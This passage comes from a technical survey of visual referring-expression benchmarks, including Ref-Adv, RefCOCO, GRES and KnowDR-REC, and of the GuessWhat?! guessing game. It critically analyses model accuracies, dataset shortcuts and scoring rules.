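| "The one" | 35.1 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 21.4 |
| Words scrambled | 82.8 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 41.5 |
| One descriptor deleted | 88.0 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 51.9 |

Replacing each expression with "the one" repeats Cirik and colleagues' experiment without retraining the model. Given only that phrase, Qwen found 35.1% of the targets in RefCOCO but only 21.4% in Ref-Adv. Dong and colleagues link the difference to regularities that a model can learn if its training data came from the same source as the test. Object size may also explain part of it. The smallest targets in RefCOCO are about 105 pixels across, compared with 30 in Ref-Adv, and a model given only "the one" will probably pick something large.

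Scrambling the words lowered Qwen's accuracy by 9.9 points on RefCOCO and 16.8 on Ref-Adv. RefCOCO's short phrases have little word order to disrupt, so RefCOCOg is a fairer comparison, and accuracy there fell by 14.6 points. That is close to the drop on Ref-Adv, but Qwen started from a lower accuracy on Ref-Adv, so its relative drop was larger there, at 29% compared with 16% on RefCOCOg.

People also lost about 14 points on RefCOCOg when the words were scrambled. Akula and colleagues' workers found about 97% of the targets from intact expressions and 83.7% from scrambled ones. The two experiments used different voting rules, so the comparison is rough. Still, Qwen seems to have depended on word order in RefCOCOg about as much as people did, and its high score there isn't evidence that it ignores order.

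### Does Ref-Adv need every descriptor?

The deletion result is weaker evidence than Dong and colleagues suggest. They take the 6.4-point drop on Ref-Adv, from 58.3% to 51.9%, as a sign that it has far fewer shortcuts than the older datasets. But the drop on RefCOCO was 4.7 points, which isn't much smaller.

If every descriptor were necessary, deleting one would leave at least two objects that fit, and even a perfect reader would guess right at most about half the time. Qwen was right 58.3% of the time with the full expression, so we would expect its accuracy to fall to around 29%. It fell by only 6.4 points, to about 52%, so many of the expressions must have contained a descriptor that Qwen did not need.

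The writing procedure allows this. Suppose the red mug's handle were on the right. "Handle on the left" would then fit only the target, and "blue" would be redundant. GPT-4o would still have one attribute separating the blue mugs from the red one and another separating the blue mugs from each other, and the annotators would still see a hard distractor, the other blue mug. Nobody checks whether the second attribute alone excludes everything else.

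This can't be the whole explanation. If only the handle mattered and the deletion removed it half the time, Qwen should still have lost about 15 points. The model that made the deletions couldn't see the pictures, so it may often have removed details that weren't needed to identify the object. Qwen may also have already been overlooking some necessary descriptors, in which case removing them wouldn't lower its score.

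RefCOCO's result gives another reason to distrust this check. Without its only descriptor, "giraffe on left" is just "giraffe", which fits every giraffe in the picture. Accuracy should have fallen sharply on phrases like this, yet Qwen still scored 88.0%. Perhaps the rewriting often removed only part of a clue, such as by turning "far left person" into "left person". Testing the shortened expressions on people would show how many still identify one object.

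### More distractors or harder ones?

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 34 points lower on Ref-Adv than on RefCOCO. Dong and colleagues partly attribute the gap to RefCOCO's lack of distractors, saying that most of its items have only one. But in their table, RefCOCO averages 3.99 distractors and Ref-Adv 4.01. Both can be true if a few crowded photographs raise RefCOCO's average. Ref-Adv never has fewer than two distractors, so a typical Ref-Adv picture may have somewhat more than a typical RefCOCO one.

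That is unlikely to explain 34 points. On Ref-Adv-s, the 1,142 public items of Ref-Adv, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored only 70.1% on pictures with two or three distractors. It scored 56.6% on pictures with seven or more, so the number of distractors does matter for this model. It didn't seem to matter for Qwen3.6-35B, a later model. *FORUM* reports that model's accuracy, averaged over three IoU cutoffs, as 50.9% with two or three distractors and 54.3% with seven or more.

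The kind of distractor is a better explanation. Dong and colleagues looked at individual failures and found that models often chose the hard distractor, as we would expect if the models had matched part of the expression and missed the rest.

Other differences between the two benchmarks could contribute, though. Ref-Adv's expressions are longer (11.5 words on average), some of its targets are smaller, and 21% of its expressions contain a negation, compared with 1% in RefCOCO. Negation may not be a cause, since Qwen3.6-35B did better on negated expressions (57.5%) than on the others (48.7%), again averaged over three cutoffs.

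### How models have done on Ref-Adv

Dong and colleagues tested 13 models on the full benchmark, in most cases both with and without a request to reason step by step. These are some of the results at the usual IoU cutoff:

| Accuracy on Ref-Adv (%) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, numbered candidates | 52.3 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9 | 59.1 |
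| InternVL-3-78B | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, numbered candidates | 40.8 | 45.2 |

GPT-4o has the best score, but it didn't have to give coordinates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are poor at that, so a separate program outlined and numbered the objects, and the models only had to choose a number. The numbers alone weren't enough for a high score, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had them too and came last. GPT-4o had also written most of the expressions, using numbered pictures and differences it had identified itself, which may have made them easier for GPT-4o than for other models.

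Reasoning raised the larger models' scores by roughly 4 to 11 points but did not help the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Dong and colleagues argue that reasoning helps on Ref-Adv because the task requires several steps, whereas on RefCOCO it mostly adds words and chances for error. Results on the public subset are mixed. Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-72B to reason lowered its score on that subset from 54.0% to 52.4%.

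Training a model to reason raised scores more than asking it to reason. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.2% on the subset, or 52.3% when asked to reason, while the version trained for reasoning scored 59.5%. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the three scores were 23.5%, 25.2% and 44.4%.

Increasing model size has helped little since then. Qwen3.5-397B scored 68.0% on the subset, only 0.7 points more than the 27-billion-parameter model of the same generation. People do better. The *Ref-Adv* project page reports 90.3% for a "high" human expert and 80.6% for a "medium" one on a random selection of items. The annotators had approved every expression, but only after seeing the correct box, so their approval doesn't mean that each of them had found the target unaided. The highest realistic score is probably nearer 90% than 100%.

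Scores from later in 2026 are similar. *FORUM* reports 65.1% on the subset for Qwen3.6-35B and 64.7% for Google's open model Gemma-4-31B. Combining their answers with those of a third model, Nemotron, based on agreement raised accuracy to 69.8%. Always picking the best of the three boxes would have given 78.2%, so all three models missed the target on more than a fifth of the items. These shared failures limit the gain from combining models, which relies on different model families making different mistakes.

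Gao and colleagues tested the same models on old and new benchmarks, which makes it possible to see whether a high RefCOCO score predicts a high Ref-Adv score:

| Accuracy (%) | RefCOCO | Ref-L4 | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReferFlow (2 billion parameters) | 94.6 | 94.3 | 67.7 |
| WeDetect-Ref (2 billion) | 94.2 | 93.9 | 52.5 |
| Youtu-VL (4 billion) | 93.2 | 83.3 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 92.5 | 90.2 | 66.7 |
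| Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | 90.1 | 88.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL (2 billion) | 87.4 | 85.4 | 42.5 |

Among models that score near or above 90% on RefCOCO, a high score doesn't show that a model reads the whole expression. WeDetect-Ref is within half a point of ReferFlow on RefCOCO but 15 points behind it on Ref-Adv. Youtu-VL scores higher than the small Qwen3.5 on RefCOCO but 11 points lower on Ref-Adv. Gao and colleagues made ReferFlow by training the Qwen3-VL model in the last row to break a complex expression into steps and locate an object at each one. This training raised its Ref-Adv score by 25 points, so a small model can do much better on these expressions without getting bigger.

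These Ref-Adv scores are for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and open models, not the strongest models of late 2026. *BOP-Refer* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on referring expressions, but on a different task, in which models must draw a box around every matching object, including any parts hidden from view.

Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, on their own benchmark, which scores the steps as well as the final answer. In one group of items, the model must use each object to find the next, such as a table and then the mug on it. GPT-5.6 Sol got the last step right in 37.8% of these items but every step right in only 24.0%. More than a third of its correct final answers therefore followed a mistake in an earlier step, though some of those mistakes may have been just badly drawn boxes.

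## What else has been done to make referring expressions harder?

Nobody checked which details each Ref-Adv expression needed, and checking this by hand for thousands of photographs would be slow. A program can check this for a computer-generated scene because it has a complete list of the objects and their properties.

### Artificial scenes

*CLEVR-Ref+* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reused the pictures from CLEVR, a VQA test with rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. It turned CLEVR's questions into referring expressions, so "How many cyan cubes are there?" became "The cyan cubes". Each expression comes with a small program that finds its objects step by step, so researchers know the correct answer to every step as well as the final one.

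They could therefore see which kinds of expression led to more errors. MattNet chose the right box 60.9% of the time overall, but only 45.4% when it had to find something with the same colour, size, shape or material as another object. RMI, a model that marks the target's pixels instead of drawing a box, had an average IoU of 0.91 on simple descriptions without an ordinal and 0.27 on those with one, such as "second from left".

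They also built their own model, IEP-Ref, which runs a small neural network for each step, and looked at what it had selected at each one. Most steps worked as intended. The exception was a step that should only have passed on an object already found. Its output often looked more like everything except that object, but the next step usually recovered, so the final score would not have shown the problem.

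The paper's abstract also claims that IEP-Ref can identify expressions that fit nothing in the picture, even though it wasn't trained on such cases. But on 10,000 of these expressions, it left the picture unmarked only a little more than a quarter of the time.

All this control makes the task less realistic. There are only three shapes, and the expressions contain phrases like "the second one of the big thing(s) from front". Success on the task may not carry over to ordinary speech about ordinary objects.

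### Distractors from other photographs

For *Cops-Ref*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) returned to real photographs, using GQA, a VQA dataset that lists the objects in each photograph with their attributes and relations. A program put these into templates for six kinds of logic, producing expressions such as "The apple that is not red" and "The bag that has the same color as the sweater".

One photograph contains only so many similar objects, so they added 12 more for each test expression, three of each of four kinds. The model had to choose among all the objects in all 13 photographs, about 260 on average. The table shows how CM-Att-Erase, one of the best models of the time, did with different additions:

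| Photographs added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4 |
| Without the target's category | 71.3 |
| With the target's category | 47.1 |
| With the target's category and attributes | 43.4 |
| With all the objects mentioned, in different relations | 48.4 |
| All twelve | 28.0 |

Candidates' similarity to the target lowered the model's accuracy more than their number did. Accuracy was 24 points lower with the photographs that include the target's category than with those that lack it. The model had about as many candidates in both cases, since random choice would score 1.8% with the first set and 1.7% with the second.

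The extra photographs also weakened the shortcuts that Cirik and colleagues had found in RefCOCOg. GroundeR, a simpler model, scored 27.1% without the expression when it had one photograph, but only 2.2% with all 13. When the words were scrambled, it lost 23% of its accuracy with one photograph and 31% with 13. These scores come from retrained versions of the model, so the same caution applies as to Cirik and colleagues' results.

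Cops-Ref gives up the single shared scene, which makes the task less realistic, since people rarely describe a mug to someone who is looking at 13 unrelated photographs. Its templates may also have made ordinals easier. Expressions with ordinals were the hardest in CLEVR-Ref+ but the easiest in Cops-Ref. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the expressions' simpler structure, but "the first glass from the left" fits something in many photographs, so the program added other details to make it unique. A model could sometimes use those details and ignore the ordinal.

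### Expressions altered to fit nothing

*FineCops-Ref* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also starts from GQA, but it uses one photograph at a time and grades each item by how much information is needed to identify the target. If there is only one mug, even "the small blue mug to the left of the laptop" is level 1. At level 2, another object shares the target's category, and one attribute or relation separates them. At level 3, at least two attributes or relations are needed.

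MM-GDINO-L, an object detector that accepts text, scored 85.1% at level 1, where the name of the object was enough to identify it, but only 43.5% and 42.9% at levels 2 and 3, where it wasn't. CogVLM, which is built on a language model, scored lower at level 1 (74.6%) but much higher at levels 2 and 3 (62.5% and 57.1%).

The test set also has 9,814 expressions and 8,507 photographs that were altered so that the expression no longer fits anything in the photograph. A language model replaced or swapped words in the expressions, and an image-editing model changed objects in the photographs. Some photographs were mirrored, which makes "left" wrong.

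Here, a model gets credit only if, among its boxes for the original item and the altered one, the box with the highest confidence is the correct box for the original. It doesn't have to answer "nothing" for the altered item. A model that found every target but was equally confident about the altered items would get about half. CogVLM found 64.7% of the targets in the ordinary test, but scored 46.7% when it also had to rank them above its boxes for altered expressions.

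Training on altered expressions raised the score of a smaller detector, MM-GDINO-T, from 50.1% to 65.4% on this ranking test, and lowered its ordinary accuracy by less than two points. But rejecting an altered expression is harder than ranking a pair, because in use a model sees one expression without its altered twin and needs a confidence threshold for accepting it.

### Several targets or none

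*GRES* (2023) introduced gRefCOCO, a dataset in which "nothing matches" can be the correct answer. It extends RefCOCO to 278,232 expressions, of which 80,022 fit several objects and 32,202 fit none. A second person checked each expression by selecting the objects it described, if any.

When annotators could write any expression that matched nothing in the picture, they wrote things like "dog" for pictures without dogs. The researchers therefore required the expression to be related to the picture. For example, "the kid in blue" was allowed if there were children but none wore blue. Annotators who couldn't think of a suitable expression could borrow a misleading one from another picture.

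The usual score assumes one true box and one predicted box, so *GREC* (2023) replaces it. Under the new rule, an item is correct only if every true box has a matching prediction, with an IoU of at least 0.5, and no predicted boxes are left over. If nothing in the image matches the expression, the model must predict no boxes. With one target and one prediction, the rule gives the same result as the old score.

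On the mug table, "the blue mugs" refers to four mugs. A model that returns only three of them scores zero, as does one that returns all four and a red one. A model that had a 90% chance of boxing each mug correctly, independently of the others, and never added extra boxes would get only 66% of such items right.

Scoring models that mark pixels also needs a special case, because IoU is zero divided by zero when the true area and the predicted area are both empty. When the true area is empty, the researchers set the score to 1 if the model marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

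Two more figures guard against easy strategies. No-target accuracy is the share of empty cases in which the model returns nothing. Target accuracy is the share of the other cases in which it returns something, right or wrong. A model that always returned nothing would score 100% on no-target accuracy and zero on target accuracy. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GREx*, compared ways for their model, ReLA, to decide how many boxes to return:

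| ReLA on the validation set (%) | Items fully correct | No-target accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of boxes | 42.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Boxes above a confidence cutoff | 58.2 | 32.0 | 99.98 |
| Predict the number first | 61.9 | 56.4 | 96.3 |

Even the best version drew a box in about 44% of the cases where nothing in the picture matched the expression. One failure was "Guy in black top with blue hat standing on the right", which described someone in the picture correctly except for the black top. MDETR, an older model adapted with a confidence cutoff, got 42.7% of items fully correct, although such models often exceed 85% on RefCOCO.

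The stricter rule loses information about near misses. An empty answer is also hard to interpret, because a model that failed to detect any of the children gets the same credit for "the kid in blue" as one that detected them all and found that none wore blue.

### Facts from outside the picture

In the benchmarks so far, everything a model needs is in the expression and the picture. For *KnowDR-REC*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted expressions that also require knowledge of the world, such as who carried a country's flag at the Olympics. They took questions about people from text-only question-answering datasets, had GPT-4o turn them into descriptions, and found photographs on Wikipedia showing at least four people. The resulting benchmark has 1,042 items.

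Uniqueness is harder to guarantee with this kind of expression. One of the paper's examples is "the 2022 Nobel laureate in Physics", but three people shared that prize, so the expression is unique only if the photograph shows just one of them.

For the negative expressions, GPT-4o changed one fact (a person, a relation or a date, for example) and rewrote the sentence around it. People then checked that it no longer fitted anyone in the photograph. Jin, Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, including these six:

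| Model (%) | Names the person | Finds the person | Draws a box when nobody fits | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 21.9 | 97.1 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 44.1 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| Grok-2 Vision | 71.0 | 56.7 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 61.4 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 39.8 | 64.6 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.6 | 60.6 | 100.0 | 52.3 |

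Gemini 2.5 Pro usually identified the person described but failed to place a box around them. When the person wasn't in the image, it still drew a box nearly every time it was asked for one, though it did fairly well when asked only whether the person was there. Its boxes are therefore poor evidence of how well it can interpret a referring expression.

The Qwen models had the opposite problem. When Qwen-VL-Max named the wrong person, it still found the right one 59.0% of the time, though random choice among four or more people would succeed at most a quarter of the time. Jin, Wu and colleagues suspect memorised associations. A more mundane explanation is that the target may often be the most prominent person in the photograph, because they searched Wikipedia by the target's name. Replacing the expressions with "the person" would help to distinguish these explanations.

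They also point out that when Qwen-VL-Plus drew a box for a negative expression, it chose the original person 59.6% of the time, close to its 64.6% on correct expressions. This isn't necessarily a shortcut either, since a listener may still know which politician a description refers to when one date in it is wrong. The model's mistake is that it doesn't point out the error.

### Separate scores for perception and reasoning

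Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RefBench-PRO*, divided 6,000 items equally among six aspects. They count three as perception:

- **Attribute:** a visible property, such as colour
- **Position:** where the target is relative to a different kind of object
- **Interaction:** its place among objects of its own kind, such as third from the left

and three as reasoning:

- **Relation:** a comparison with another object, such as having the same colour
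- **Commonsense:** what the object is for, without naming it
- **Reject:** a description that fits nothing

Accuracy here is averaged over IoU cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.9, so it runs lower than a normal RefCOCO score. Of the 24 models tested, Qwen3-VL-8B did best, with 73.3% on perception and 68.6% on reasoning (excluding Reject). GPT-5 scored 27.2% and 24.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.9% and 7.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more than half of the Ref-Adv targets at the usual cutoff, so its low scores here are probably due more to problems with coordinates than with language.

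Across models, reasoning scores were about six points lower than perception scores. The researchers interpret this as a failure to get from seeing to reasoning, but targets were also smaller in the reasoning groups, Relation and Commonsense, where they filled about 6% of the picture, against 8% to 11% in the perception groups. The researchers' own analysis shows that accuracy falls steeply as targets shrink, so target size could explain some of the gap.

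The models were very poor at rejection. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly returned nothing for 15.8% of the Reject items, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 3.1%. When they were asked for a yes or no answer instead, they scored 64.2% and 55.1% respectively, while guessing would score 50%.

Gao, Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 similar examples, first with written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded increasingly accurate boxes. The trained model, Ref-R1, scored 67.5% overall, up from 48.5%. Nearly half of that gain came from Reject, where the score rose from 3.1% to 58.2%. The training and test items came from the same automatic process, so the model may partly have learned the style of the test. Its gains on other benchmarks were smaller, at 4.4 points on Ref-L4 and 2.1 on the RefCOCO sets.

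### Length and wording

As with Ref-L4, longer expressions can simply add redundant clues. *A Large-Scale Human-Centric Benchmark for Referring Expression Comprehension in the LMM Era* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) took length furthest with HC-RefLoCo, whose descriptions of people average 93.2 words, nearly four times as long as Ref-L4's. One describes a firefighter with blond hair in a bun who is holding a framed certificate and is second from the right, though her position alone would be enough to identify her.

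The best of the 24 models tested on HC-RefLoCo found 85.8% of the targets, while CogVLM found 66.0%, so some models had trouble with long descriptions. But reading a long text is a different skill from combining clues. *MHPR* (2026) similarly argues that HC-RefLoCo mainly tests explicit matches between text and picture and can't assess reasoning about intentions or social relations.

Liu, Liu and colleagues met the same problem while building CLEVR-Ref+. The original CLEVR program had a 50% chance of mentioning each of four attributes, so 11 of the 16 possible combinations included at least two. Those descriptions often fitted very few objects, and models could find the target without following the rest of the expression. The researchers changed the program to vary how many objects remained after each description. They could do this only because they had a full list of objects and a template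 to fill.

Templates make the language easier, though. Liu, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the template sentences in FineCops-Ref, and CogVLM's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.7%. The templates always put the target first, so a model could pick it out without parsing the sentence. Some of the drop may also come from less clear rewordings. Rewording also made altered expressions harder to detect from the text alone. Without the images, a grammar checker could tell original from altered sentences 54.6% of the time before rewording and 50.2% after, which is about chance.

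## How does GuessWhat?! work?

In GuessWhat?!, a series of yes-or-no questions takes the place of the finished expression.

### The rules

Both players see the same photograph. A program picks one object in it at random and reveals it only to the answerer. The questioner asks about the object, and the answerer replies "yes", "no" or "N/A" (not applicable). "N/A" is for ambiguous questions and for questions that can't be answered from the photograph, such as whether a man is wearing glasses when his face is out of view.

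The questioner can see the photograph while asking questions, but sees the list of possible targets only when ready to guess. The questioner gets one guess, and the pair wins if it is correct. Each question carries a small penalty, which gives players a reason to ask informative ones.

De Vries and colleagues compared GuessWhat?! with ReferItGame by looking up the same objects in both collections. One ReferItGame player described a doughnut as "doughnut in the middle with green frosting". The GuessWhat?! player asked whether the target was edible, on the oval plate, green, and the whole doughnut. Few people would describe a doughnut as edible, but the question makes sense when the target could be anything in the picture.

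### One game, question by question

In one published game, the photograph shows seven cows and a wooden stick, and the target is one of the cows. Mazuecos, Testoni and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of effective and referring questions in GuessWhat?!*, worked out how many candidates remained after each reply:

| What the questioner learned | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 |
| It is a cow | 7 |
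| It isn't the big cow in the middle | 6 |
| It isn't on the left | 4 |
| It is on the right | 1 |
| It is the first cow near the camera | 1 |

The first two questions removed one object each. As with the eight mugs, three questions could have been enough, but this player used five.

These counts are estimates. Mazuecos and colleagues had a model answer each question for every object in the picture, and kept the objects that got the same answer as the target. The model's answers are right only about 79% of the time. The drop from four candidates to one is especially doubtful, because their copy of the dialogue has "in the front?" where the original has "On the right?". They interpret the last question as a check on a guess the player had already made, but the player may have seen more than one cow on the right.

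### The games people played

De Vries and colleagues took their photographs from COCO. They dropped objects smaller than 500 square pixels and kept photographs with 3 to 20 objects. Unlike RefCOCO, GuessWhat?! doesn't require a second object of the target's category, so some targets are the only object of their category in the photograph. A questioner who learns that the target is a dog may therefore already know which object it is.

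The players came from Mechanical Turk. To qualify, they had to win ten games with fewer than four mistakes or disconnections. More than 10,000 people took part, and the ten most active played over 2,000 games each.

The collection has 155,280 dialogues, with 821,889 questions, about 134,073 objects in 66,537 images. The figure of 831,889 questions in the paper's introduction must be a misprint, since the paper's statistics have the lower number. De Vries and colleagues report an average of 5.2 questions per game, although their totals work out at 5.3. The answers are fairly balanced, with 52.2% "no", 45.6% "yes" and 2.2% "N/A". All the games on one image go into the same part of the data (training, validation or test), so no test image appears in the training data. The original download later became unavailable, but CompGuessWhat?!'s *GuessWhat?! game* page offers a copy.

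Players won 84.6% of the games, lost 8.4% and left 7.0% unfinished, for example because somebody disconnected. They won 91% of the games they finished. These rates are slightly inflated because the researchers kept only the winning games from people who failed to qualify.

People won about 95% of games with three objects but only about 70% with 20. Random guessing would win 33% and 5% of those games. Players almost always found the largest objects but found the smallest only about 60% of the time. Crowded photographs probably have smaller objects, so the number of objects may not explain the whole drop in win rate. Players also did worse on targets near the edge of the picture and on things that tend to come in groups, such as bananas and books.

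### Why did people need so many questions?

Players usually asked about broad categories first, such as "person", "food" or "vehicle", and then about places and colours. This resembles a search that halves the candidates with each question, but the number of questions grew faster than halving would require, so the players' search was less efficient.

With three objects, a questioner who splits the candidates as evenly as possible needs 1.7 questions on average, and so does one who asks about the objects one by one. With 20 objects, the first needs 4.4 and the second 10.5. Even splitting makes the number of questions grow logarithmically with the number of objects, while going one by one makes it grow linearly. De Vries and colleagues found that people's average grew faster than logarithmically but slower than linearly. They suggest three reasons:

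- The questioner can't see the list of objects and may think there are more candidates than there are.
- Some people prefer to go through the objects one by one.
- Some people ask an extra question to confirm their guess, which is useful if the answerer may have made a mistake.

The first and third reasons can explain why people ask more questions, but they don't easily explain the faster growth. If someone always sees twice as many candidates as there are, they need only one more halving question, whether the picture has three objects or 20. Asking a question to confirm the answer also adds just one to the total. Either effect would make the growth faster only if it became stronger in crowded pictures.

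Going through objects one by one would make the number of questions grow faster as objects are added. But de Vries and colleagues write that people tend to do this when a scene has few objects, which is when it adds the fewest questions. Another possible reason is that a crowded picture may not offer an easy question that splits its objects in half. "Is it a cow?" is a natural first question, but it ruled out only the stick.

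Some evidence suggests that people confirm their guesses. Mazuecos and colleagues found that 26% of human games ended with a question that fitted the target and nothing else in the picture. People won 95% of these games and 80% of the rest. Part of this gap probably comes from unfinished games, which seem to count as losses and often stop before players can confirm anything. If all the unfinished games were in the second group, people would have won about 88% of the finished games in that group. Players who confirm may also be more careful in general, so the confirming question itself may not have helped them win.

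### Answering

De Vries and colleagues split the game into answering, guessing and asking, and trained a separate model for each task.

The answering model gets a question and some information about the target, and chooses "yes", "no" or "N/A". An LSTM, a network that reads words in order, turns the question into a list of numbers. The researchers could add up to four other inputs:

- the target's category, such as "cow"
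- its position, as eight numbers for the edges, centre, width and height of its bounding box
- a crop of the photograph around the target
- the whole photograph

An image-recognition network called VGG processes the crop and the photograph. A small network then combines all the inputs and chooses the answer. It doesn't receive earlier questions or answers.

| Input besides the question | Test error (%) |
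|---|---|
| None | 41.2 |
| Whole photograph | 39.8 |
| Position | 31.3 |
| Crop | 29.2 |
| Category | 25.7 |
| Category and position | 21.5 |
| Category, position and crop | 22.1 |
| Category, position and whole photograph | 23.5 |

Always answering "no" gives an error of 50.9%, and a model can do a little better using only the wording of the question. The best model, with an error of 21.5%, uses the object's category and position but no part of the picture. Adding a crop of the object made it slightly worse. The crop should show things that the category leaves out, such as colour, but the researchers used the output of VGG's last layer, which scores the image against 1,000 kinds of object. Those scores mostly provide the same information as the category, but less reliably.

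The best model's accuracy depends on the type of question. In *Imagining Grounded Conceptual Representations from Perceptual Information in Situated Guessing Games*, Suglia, Vergari and colleagues (2020) found that it was right on 97.1% of questions about broad categories ("is it an animal?"), 88.8% of questions about particular kinds of object ("is it the dog?"), and only 61.8% of questions about colour. The model has no access to the target's colour and can only go by what is usual for the category.

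The Oracle model answered only 67.5% of location questions correctly, even though it had the target's coordinates. Many of these questions depend on where other objects are, and the model didn't have their coordinates. Mazuecos and colleagues measured 58% accuracy on questions about order, such as whether the target is third from the left.

### Guessing

The guessing model reads a complete dialogue and picks the target from the list of objects. It represents each object by its category and position, because these had worked best for the answering model. It converts the dialogue and each object into lists of numbers, then chooses the object whose list best matches the dialogue's.

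De Vries and colleagues tried two ways of reading the dialogue. An LSTM reads it as one long string of words. A hierarchical network, HRED, first summarises each question and answer, then combines the summaries. They tested each with and without VGG's features for the whole photograph:

| Guesser | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| LSTM | 27.9 | 38.7 |
| HRED | 32.6 | 39.0 |
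| LSTM with photograph | 26.1 | 39.5 |
| HRED with photograph | 27.4 | 39.6 |
| Random choice | 82.9 | 82.9 |

The best model, the plain LSTM, had an error rate about four times that of people, even though its input was dialogues written by people. The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, because the people in the table chose their own questions and could keep asking until they felt ready to guess, while the model was given someone else's dialogue.

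In another way, the comparison makes the model look too good. The human error is the share of finished games that the questioner lost. Suglia and colleagues give the same scores for people and the LSTM in a table that covers only games people won. If the LSTM was scored only on those games, the human error on them is zero by definition, and the LSTM failed on 38.7% of dialogues that had been enough for a person to identify the object.

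The photograph didn't help either model. De Vries and colleagues suggest that VGG's features are too coarse, and that the dialogue and the list of objects already contain most of the visual information. For example, the list already included a cow and its location, so the guesser didn't have to find the cow in the picture.

The way they added the photograph also limited how much it could help. VGG produced a single description of the whole scene, the same for every candidate. Even if that description recorded something red, it didn't connect the red to a particular object. Adding the photograph also lowered the error on training games but raised it on test games, as we would expect if the models were memorising pictures.

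### Asking

The asking model gets the photograph and the dialogue so far, and writes the next question. It is an HRED network with VGG's features for the photograph. Write I for the image, q for a question and a for an answer. Training maximises

Σ log P(qⱼ | q₁, a₁, …, qⱼ₋₁, aⱼ₋₁, I)

where the sum runs over all the questions in the human games. This teaches the model to write what a person would probably have asked at that point. As with the ordinary training of Mao and colleagues' speaker, nothing in the formula rewards a question for being useful. *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017) later applied reinforcement learning to the game.

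De Vries and colleagues tested the model by playing whole games. It wrote a question, the answering model replied, and after five rounds the guessing model chose an object. The number of rounds was fixed because the asking model couldn't decide when to stop. The score therefore combines the errors of three models:

| Source of the questions | Guesser's test error (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 38.7 |
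| Model trained with people's answers | 53.2 |
| Model trained with the answering model's answers | 66.0 |
| No dialogue, random choice | 82.9 |

Training with the original answers worked better than training with the answering model's replies, which is surprising because the answering model also gives the replies in a test game. But the questions in the training data came from people who had reacted to the original answers. Suppose a player asked "Is it a person?", heard "yes", and went on to ask about a red shirt. If the answering model changes the reply to "no", the asking model learns to ask about shirts after ruling out people.

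Such mismatches would be common, because the best answering model is wrong on 17.2% of training questions. If its errors were independent, about 61% of five-question games would contain at least one wrong answer.

Some generated questions were wasteful. In one game that the models lost, the question-generating model asked twice about a cat and twice about a book, and got "no" each time. The person who played the same game asked whether the target was an animal, whether it was a device and whether it was silver, then guessed correctly.

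### How much does the game test vision?

People need the photograph to play GuessWhat?!, since they have no list of objects while they are asking questions, but the best answering model and the best guessing model did not use it.

Someone who had never seen the cow photograph could follow most of that game from the list of objects. The categories rule out the stick, the coordinates separate left, middle and right, and a large box near the bottom probably belongs to a cow near the camera. Many other games can be followed in the same way. Mazuecos and colleagues sorted human questions by type and found that 40% were about location, 38% named a category and 15.5% were about colour. A question could count under more than one type.

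The obvious check is to take the categories away. Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel Attention*, did this with the original LSTM guesser and with their own models, which also get image features from each object's region:

| Guesser's test error (%) | With categories | Without categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' baseline | 39.0 | 46.4 |
| Parallel attention | 36.6 | 40.3 |

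The parallel attention model goes through the dialogue one question and answer at a time and adjusts how much weight it gives to each object and each part of the picture. The best of these models is only 2.1 points better than the LSTM when both are given the object categories, but 11.1 points better when neither is. So visual information can help a guesser a great deal, but the standard test supplies the categories, which hides most of the benefit.

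Suglia and colleagues estimated how much perfect category labels help a guesser. They trained a classifier to recognise each object from its crop, and it was right 65% of the time. GDSE, a later guessing model, found 63.0% of targets with the true categories, 51.0% with the classifier's predictions and 46.0% with no categories. Having to recognise the objects first therefore lowered its accuracy by 12 percentage points. A better classifier would reduce this loss, so its size reflects image recognition at the time as much as the game.

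The labels also cause a problem when the objects are unfamiliar. The original models learn a separate list of numbers for each of COCO's categories, so they have no useful list for an object outside those categories, such as an antelope. In *CompGuessWhat?!*, Suglia, Konstas and colleagues (2020) had the original models play whole games with objects from categories outside the training data. Their success rate fell from 41.5% to 28.4%, even though random choice did slightly better on the new pictures (18.6%) than on the old ones (15.8%). All three models had to handle the new objects, so the drop doesn't show which of them failed.

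Better use of the picture can also help the answering model. In *Modulating early visual processing by language*, De Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017) let the question change the strength of an image network's internal signals from the earliest layers on, so the network can process the same crop differently for a question about colour and one about shape. With category and position also available, this cut the error from 21.5% to 19.5%. Adding the crop through the same network without this change raised the error to 22.6%.

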